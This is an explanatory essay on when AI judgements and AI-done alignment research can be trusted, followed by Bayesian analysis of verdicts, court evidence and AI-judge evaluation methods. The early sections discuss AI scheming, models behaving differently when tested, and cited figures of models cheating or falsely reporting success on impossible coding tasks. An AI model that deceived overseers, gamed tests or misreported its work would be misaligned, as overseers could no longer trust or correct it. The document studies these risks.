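Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, objected that a training process can only select for what its judges reward. If people can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, training an AI on their approval will teach it to exploit their mistakes. He gave the example of a foundation that wrongly believes advanced AI is decades away and offers a prize for the best criticism of its views, but whose panel always chooses a reassuring essay. An AI trained on the panel's choices will also write reassuring essays. The panel couldn't certify the AI either, because it would apply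 the same bad judgement to the test.

Clymer agreed that training an AI to repeat people's current opinions would fail. He proposed training it to imitate how reasonable people *improve* their opinions, for example by changing their minds when new evidence arrives. If the AI did this well and wasn't secretly working against its developers, he expected it to reach conclusions about as good as those people would reach with much more time. He thought most of the remaining difficulty was detecting or preventing such deception. Yudkowsky doubted that even the first simulated researcher would be safe.

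The reply is an improvement, because we can test how someone responds to evidence on questions with known answers. But a way of changing one's mind that works when mistakes are soon discovered may work badly when they aren't. Step 4 is also too strong. A kind and honest musician might run a central bank badly, and that wouldn't show that the kindness was faked. Likewise, an AI could fail at a new task because it lacks a skill that the earlier tasks didn't require.

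Whether small steps help depends on what happens to errors along the way. Suppose each handover adds one unit of error and each system passes on a share *c* of the error it inherited. Then

new error = c × old error + 1

If each system removes half of the errors it inherits (*c* = 0.5), the total never exceeds 2 units. If it removes none (*c* = 1), ten handovers produce 10 units. If errors make the next system worse at finding errors, *c* may be greater than 1, and at *c* = 1.5 ten handovers produce about 113 units. Clymer hopes for the first case and compares it to a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a small push. Making the steps smaller does not answer Yudkowsky's objection, which implies that *c* is close to 1 or higher for the errors that matter, because training by people who can't see a mistake doesn't teach a system to remove it.

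### Research with and without feedback

The disagreement may be smaller for some kinds of alignment research than for others. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates *empirical* alignment research from *conceptual* research. Empirical work, such as testing whether a monitor catches an AI that sabotages its code, resembles ordinary science because an experiment can show that an idea is wrong. For conceptual research, such as working out which kinds of evidence could ever show that a superintelligence is safe, the main test is for people to think about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak test.

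Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical part, because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He hopes AI systems could then do a huge amount of empirical work, including experiments on better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

Carlsmith argues that human researchers might recognise a human colleague's solution to the alignment problem but not an AI's. So even if they could solve the problem by themselves, which would require recognising a solution, they might not be able to judge an AI's solution. When colleagues present an argument, we judge the argument itself, but we also have evidence about how they produced it, such as reason to think they were honestly trying to get it right. We may have much less evidence of this kind about an AI, so we would need to be better at judging its arguments. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment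 research is any good.

### Behavioural tests for deference

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt, considers how to test an AI before letting it do nearly all the work of developing its successors and managing the risks. Such an AI would need both technical skill and good judgement on questions with little or no feedback.

Greenblatt assumes that developers have separately ruled out several ways in which tests could be very misleading. Under these assumptions, the AI isn't *scheming*, meaning secretly working against its developers while pretending to be safe. Nobody has tampered with its training or can take control of it later. The AI also doesn't act differently when it notices it is being tested, as AI models sometimes do. Without these assumptions, an excellent test result could come from an AI that behaves well only during tests.

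Greenblatt expects testing to be hard. The real work might occupy thousands of copies of the AI for months, and a rehearsal on that scale would be impractical. Some of the work, such as building a smarter AI, would also be too dangerous to rehearse. Tests will therefore be smaller and safer than the real work, and developers will have to show that good behaviour carries over. He suggests using quick tests for everyday improvements and occasionally checking them against slower, more accurate ones. Developers should also prefer training methods they have reason to think will work, because trying method after method until one passes would make the test results meaningless.

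Greenblatt expects these tests to provide a useful signal but not a high level of assurance. He puts the chance that AI systems would manage the risks at perhaps more than 90%, given a good starting point and a month or so of lead over other dangers. But that estimate assumes the good starting point, and developers would use the tests to find out whether they have it.

### How honest researchers could mislead

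Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, also set scheming aside and argue that even honest AI researchers could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Much alignment research consists of what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

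This weakens Carlsmith's distinction, because empirical research involves many of these judgements. An AI that tests another for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the results. Even if the experiment is easy to repeat, it may be hard to assess whether the AI chose a good one.

Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes will be harder to find in research done by AI than in research done by humans. One reason is that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose an AI makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 results, and reviewers can see 80 of them. Training removes 90% of the visible mistakes and none of the others. Reviewers now find 8 mistakes instead of 80, so the AI's record looks ten times better. But the total has fallen only from 100 to 28, because the 20 mistakes reviewers can't see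 are still there.

Other reasons are that AI systems may make mistakes reviewers aren't used to, produce more work than anyone can read carefully, and eventually rely on arguments humans can't follow.

Researchers can also make mistakes when they combine studies that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new AI isn't scheming, all relying on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a study gives a reassuring result 90% of the time if the AI is safe and 30% of the time if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring results would multiply the odds that it is safe by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case even a scheming AI would get reassuring results 90% of the time. The same ten results would then multiply the odds by only about 10. If scheming and safety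 were equally likely at first, the probability of scheming would now be about 9% rather than 0.002%, and further studies based on the same theory would hardly change that probability.

Science usually recovers from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a company might deploy a dangerous AI before anyone discovered the mistake. They show that failure could plausibly happen this way, but they don't establish how likely it is, and they report no experiments of their own.

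### Evidence on easy-to-hard generalisation

Developers could train an AI on tasks they can check and hope that it also learns to do tasks they can't check. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the AI may learn only to predict the results of bad tests.

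Researchers can study a related problem by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, mistakes included. They measured the result by the *performance gap recovered*:

(strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time, and a strong model is right 80% of the time when trained on the weak model's answers and 90% when trained on correct ones. Training on the weak model's answers has then recovered 20 of the 30 points, or 67%. The strong models generally did better than their supervisors but worse than they could with correct answers. This is some evidence against a simple version of Yudkowsky's objection, since a student can do better than a flawed teacher. The student probably does best when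 the teacher's mistakes are scattered, because it then has no pattern to copy. A panel that always rewards reassuring essays makes the same mistake every time, so a student could learn to copy it.

Bowkis and colleagues cite more recent evidence from developers' 2026 tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, though newer models have since appeared. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so they could recognise every false success. On a conceptual question, a principal might not be able to tell a failed attempt from a good one. The figures don't show how often that happens, but they give good reason not to treat a high success rate on solvable tasks as a measure of honesty on harder ones.

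### Tests that withhold the answers

The most direct way to test these positions is to ask an AI questions whose answers its trainers and supervisors can't check but someone else knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of such questions.

One option is to use research finished after the AI's training data end. The AI could continue a project from its early notes, or predict which of several ideas succeeded. Clymer's proposal to remove recent research from the training data serves the same purpose but requires training a separate model. Using older models is cheaper and provides more finished research to test them on, although the results may not apply to newer models.

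The choice of questions matters a lot. Suppose experts at the time were right about 180 of 200 questions. An AI that copied their opinions would score 90%. One that corrected half of their mistakes and added none would score 95%, which looks like a small improvement. But of the 20 questions the experts got wrong, the first AI would get none right and the second would get ten. Those 20 questions distinguish Clymer's hopes from Yudkowsky's fears. The test should also include questions the experts got right, because otherwise an AI that always disagreed with experts would get a perfect score.

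Evidence could also come from work that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would train an AI and decide whether to trust it, and experts would then check its answers. If the AI mainly learned to persuade the non-experts, that would support Yudkowsky's view. If it became more accurate than its trainers on questions they consistently got wrong, that would support Clymer's, unless it had learned the experts' answers from its training data.

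A longer version could test the claim about small steps. One AI would train or certify a second, which would do the same for a third, and so on, with experts checking the answers only at the end. Comparing chains of different lengths would show whether errors shrink or grow. Researchers could also plant mistakes that the first trainers can't detect and see whether any later system removes them.

The next batch of tournament questions for human forecasters resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare accuracy over the first few years with accuracy over five to eight years. This is a much better test of whether skill lasts than comparing accuracy with opinions about 2100.

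All these questions have answers that someone can eventually obtain, so none of them is quite like a question that nobody can check. A principal can reduce this gap by comparing the judge with a simple baseline on several sets of questions, each harder to check than the last. If the judge's lead persists, as the nuclear specialists' did for 25 years, the principal has more reason to expect it to continue a little further. If the lead shrinks from one set to the next, as it did for borders, the principal should expect little of it to remain on questions that are harder still.

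## What does a reliability figure say about one verdict?

The probability that a particular verdict is right depends on the other evidence about the case as well as on the judge's error rates. A principal therefore still has to work out that probability, even after learning the error rates, settling on the right reference class and finding good reason to think the rates still hold.

### Combining a verdict with other evidence

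Take an insurer whose AI judge flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, so that its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.95. By Bayes' theorem, a flag changes the odds that a claim is fraudulent as follows:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here a flag multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18. If the judge passes the claim, the factor is (1 − sensitivity)/specificity, or about 0.105.

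| Probability of fraud before the verdict | After a flag | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 49% |

If the insurer knows nothing else about a claim, the first column is the current base rate. Otherwise, it should also reflect what the insurer has learned, such as the claimant's history.

Suppose the insurer already thinks fraud is 50% likely because a receipt looks altered, and the judge flags the claim because of the same receipt. Multiplying the odds by 18 would count that evidence twice. The insurer should instead calculate the factor from the judge's error rates on claims with altered-looking receipts. If the judge flags all such claims, the factor is 1 and the flag adds no information.

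### When to accept a verdict unchecked

Suppose a check costs *c* and always reveals the right answer, while acting on a wrong verdict costs *L*. If the verdict is right with probability *p*, accepting it unchecked costs (1 − p)L on average. That is less than the cost of a check when

p > 1 − c/L

If a check costs $10 and a mistake $1,000, the insurer should accept a verdict unchecked only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

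The *p* in this rule is the probability that the particular verdict is correct, and using the judge's overall accuracy instead can lead to unnecessary checks. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, the judge classifies 95% of all claims correctly. An insurer who compared that figure with 99% would check every claim. But 99.4% of the judge's passes are correct, and passes make up 91% of its verdicts. The insurer can accept all the passes and check only the flags, about half of which are wrong.

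If a check finds only half of the mistakes, it is worth half as much, so the threshold falls to 98%. If a mistake costs $1 million, the threshold rises to 99.999%. Showing that a judge is that reliable would take about 300,000 test cases without an error, so a track record alone will almost never justify skipping the check when mistakes are very costly.

### Expert evidence in court

Courts in the United States and England consider whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to admit. In *Distinguishing exogenously and endogenously defined reliability from individual report accuracy*, Biedermann asks what a court may conclude once it has admitted the evidence. He calls the assumption that a report is probably right because its source has high sensitivity the *accuracy fallacy*.

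In his example, an examiner with the same error rates as the insurer's judge reports that two items, such as a fingermark and a suspect's print, have corresponding features. The other evidence gives a 10% chance that both came from the same person, and 1% of prints from other people would also correspond. Before the report, the probability that the features correspond is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%. The report raises this to 69%, well below the 90% that someone who committed the fallacy would expect. The probability that the suspect left the mark is lower, at 63%, because the features could correspond by coincidence.

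Errors by the examiner also limit how strong a match can be. Suppose a share *γ* of other people have the matching features, and the examiner reports a match in a share *f* of the cases where there is none. If the examiner never misses a real match, a reported match multiplies the odds that the suspect is the source by

1 / (γ + f(1 − γ))

For DNA, *γ* may be one in a billion, but if *f* is one in 1,000, the report multiplies the odds by only about 1,000.

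Biedermann concludes that examiners need more testing, but that it can't settle whether an individual report is accurate. He is right, because testing an examiner provides no information about the other evidence in the case. Studies that record only how often examiners reach the right conclusion also treat every match as equally strong evidence, however rare the features are. Testing can still add a lot. In the DNA example, if a larger test showed that *f* was one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, a reported match would be ten times as strong.

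### Using a trial judge's record

People constantly adjust for the track records of those whose judgments they use. Schauer and Spellman (2017) point out in *Calibrating Legal Judgments* that a TripAdvisor user can check whether an enthusiastic reviewer likes every hotel. But appellate courts do not openly consider a judge's record when deciding how to review that judge's decision, though some may do so without admitting it.

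A court has good reason to review some judges' decisions more closely than others'. If careful review finds serious errors in 5% of one trial judge's decisions and 30% of another's, a court with limited time will correct more errors by spending most of that time on the second judge's decisions.

But litigants rarely choose their trial judge, and it seems unfair to give some a better chance on appeal because their judge has a poor record. Trial judges might also start deciding cases to please the appellate court. Closer review can also make the records misleading. Suppose two trial judges each err in 10% of cases, and that close review catches 80% of errors while quick review catches 40%. The court will reverse the closely reviewed judge in 8% of cases and the other in 4%, which seems to confirm that the first is worse. Reviewing a random sample of each judge's decisions with the same care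 would correct this.

The fairness objection is much stronger against changing how wrong a decision must be before the court reverses it than against reading some decisions more carefully. Copus (2020), in *Statistical Precedent*, proposes using past decisions only to choose which decisions the court should read more carefully. The caseload of the US Courts of Appeals grew by 1,436% between 1960 and 2010, and judges now rely heavily on staff attorneys to help decide cases.

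Copus's *statistical precedent* is an estimate of how often a court has reversed cases like the current one. In his illustration, a narrow search finds four reversals in six similar cases, while a slightly broader one finds 21 in 231. Because the rate depends so much on the search, he uses a machine-learning model to weigh the features of a case, including who the trial judge was. If the court reverses 85% of similar cases and a staff attorney recommends upholding this one, a judge should read the briefs more closely. An estimate near 50% suggests that the law is unclear and that the court should publish an opinion to clarify it.

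Copus built a model from civil decisions made by one of these courts, the Ninth Circuit, between 1996 and 2010, and applied it to cases from 2011 and 2012. The decisions it rated as likely errors were significantly more likely to have a dissenting opinion and to receive negative treatment in later cases. This is good evidence that the model finds decisions other judges would dispute. But "error" means departing from what most panels of the court would decide, so a panel that avoided a common mistake would look wrong, as in Norris's study of refugee appeals. This flaw is tolerable if the model only leads more judges to read a decision, but it would be serious if the model decided cases.

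### Statistics about a class and decisions about a person

Some people object to basing any legal decision on such figures, because showing that something is true of many people like you does not show that it is true of you. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, examines this intuition and two standard examples of it:

- Of 100 prisoners in a yard, 99 attack a guard and one refrains. Nothing distinguishes the innocent prisoner. Jones was in the yard, so he is 99% likely to be guilty.
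- A bus injures a woman who can't identify it. The Blue Bus company runs 90% of the buses in the area.

Many philosophers think a court should not find against Jones or Blue Bus on statistical evidence alone, though it could rely on an eyewitness who was less reliable than the statistics.

Chiao replies that individual evidence depends on generalisations too. An eyewitness's testimony is worth something only because people can usually recognise and remember faces. A bail judge who considers a defendant's job, drug use and demeanour relies on beliefs about how people with those characteristics behave. A risk-assessment algorithm also relies on generalisations, but someone has tested them.

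This reply shows that other evidence relies on generalisations too, but statistical evidence still differs in an important way. An eyewitness would probably have given different testimony if Jones had stayed out of the attack, whereas the 99% figure applies equally to all 100 prisoners. The formula for combining evidence reflects this difference. A judge who declared every prisoner guilty would be right 99% of the time, but with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, each verdict would multiply the odds of guilt by 1, leaving them unchanged. A principal should therefore ask whether the judge's verdict would have been different if the case had been different.

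There is also a fairness problem that better statistics would not solve. If courts always relied on the 90% figure, Blue Bus would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus, including those its competitor caused, and the competitor would never pay. This unfairness is a good reason for courts to demand more than a high probability, but it matters much less to a software company that wants to grade a million chatbot answers and can accept a known share of mistakes.

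### Estimating the reliability of single AI verdicts

A company like that can save many checks if it knows which of an AI judge's verdicts are most likely to be right. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, present a method that accepts only the verdicts in which the judge is confident enough:

1. People label a random sample of cases, typically 500.
2. The judge gives each of these cases a verdict and a confidence score.
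3. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, the method counts how often the verdicts above it disagree with people, and calculates an upper confidence limit for the true rate.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step for as long as this limit stays below the target.

Suppose we want 90% confidence that at most 10% of verdicts above a threshold differ from people's. If 12 of 200 differ, the upper confidence limit on the disagreement rate is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 18 differ, the observed rate of 9% is still below the target, but the upper limit is about 12%, so the threshold fails.

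The method needs a good measure of confidence, and asking a model how sure it is gives a poor one. Jung and colleagues instead show the model examples of different people's choices, have it predict what each of five people would choose, and average the predictions. For GPT-4, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 percentage points to 10 on one benchmark. If a cheap judge's confidence is too low, the method passes the case to a stronger judge.

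On conversations from a public chatbot site, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, the method gave verdicts on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, consistent with its 90% confidence level. GPT-4 gave 17.5% of those verdicts, and cheaper models gave the rest. These models are now old, but the guarantee does not depend on which model is the judge.

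The method depends on the labelled cases being drawn in the same way as the new ones. When Jung and colleagues set the thresholds using answers from some chatbots and tested them on answers from others, the method still met its targets in more than 90% of trials. But all the conversations came from the same dataset, so a company with a different kind of user should not rely on this result.

The guarantee also covers the accepted verdicts as a group, so even if 90% of them agree with people, the ones just above the threshold may agree much less often. A verdict can also be wrong when people agree with it. When asked who Nikola Tesla was, one chatbot replied "A great electrical engineer", and another wrote a longer answer that called Tesla "she". The judge and every human annotator preferred the second answer.

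Jung and colleagues' method requires human labels. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate which of a panel's verdicts are risky without any. Their score combines three warning signs:

- The panel as a whole is unsure which answer is better.
- Individual judges are unsure, or their confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' responses predict.
- The judges' preferences are sensitive to changes such as swapping the order of the answers.

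The score ranks each verdict against other unlabelled cases on these signs. In one example, the panel unanimously chose the wrong answer, but the case was so sensitive to such changes that its risk score was 0.967 out of 1.

On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the panel's majority was wrong in 23% of all cases but in only 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Checking the riskier half would therefore catch 86% of the errors, compared with 50% for a random half. On a set of chatbot comparisons, it would catch 72%. A simpler method would achieve much of this gain. Checking the half of cases where the panel's average probability was closest to 50% would catch 83% of the errors on MMLU and 67% on the chatbot comparisons.

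The score is useful for deciding what to check first, but it can't replace *p* in the acceptance rule, because a risk score of 0.1 doesn't mean a 10% chance of error. In the chatbot comparisons, 19.5% of the verdicts in the lower-risk half were wrong, so an insurer with a 99% threshold could not have accepted that half. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, particularly when the judges share a bias. To turn the score into a probability, a principal needs known answers for a sample of low-risk cases.

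### How far a second judge can replace known answers

Producing known answers takes people's time. A principal who has another AI judge supply most of them saves little of that time when that judge is no better than the system it grades, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

Suppose a company wants to measure how often a model is right. It has *n* known answers, drawn at random, and unlimited verdicts from a cheap judge. It can average the verdicts and use the known answers to estimate and correct the judge's bias. The result is at most as precise as one from

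n / (1 − ρ²)

known answers without the judge, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. No other unbiased method that uses only these data does better. Dorner and colleagues then show that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. So if measuring the model would take 1,000 known answers without the judge, it takes at least 500 with it.

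The reason is that a good model makes few mistakes for the judge to find. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. Of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. The company would still need about 610 known answers instead of 1,000. If the model were right only half the time, the company would need 360 with the same judge.

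Relying on the judge's verdicts alone can also reverse a ranking, as it did in Fiedler's biology test. Suppose a judge has the right answers to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and the wrong answers to the other 20. Two models get all 80 right, but one gets 10 of the other 20 right and the other gets 15. On those 20, the judge marks right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, so the first model scores 90 and the better one 85.

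In tests on MMLU and on chatbot comparisons, the best possible saving in known answers stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one. On MMLU it was often far smaller. The saving can be larger when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes a tenth as many, the company might need only a twentieth of the known answers. Such a judge is most plausible where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a program takes days to write but a few minutes to test.
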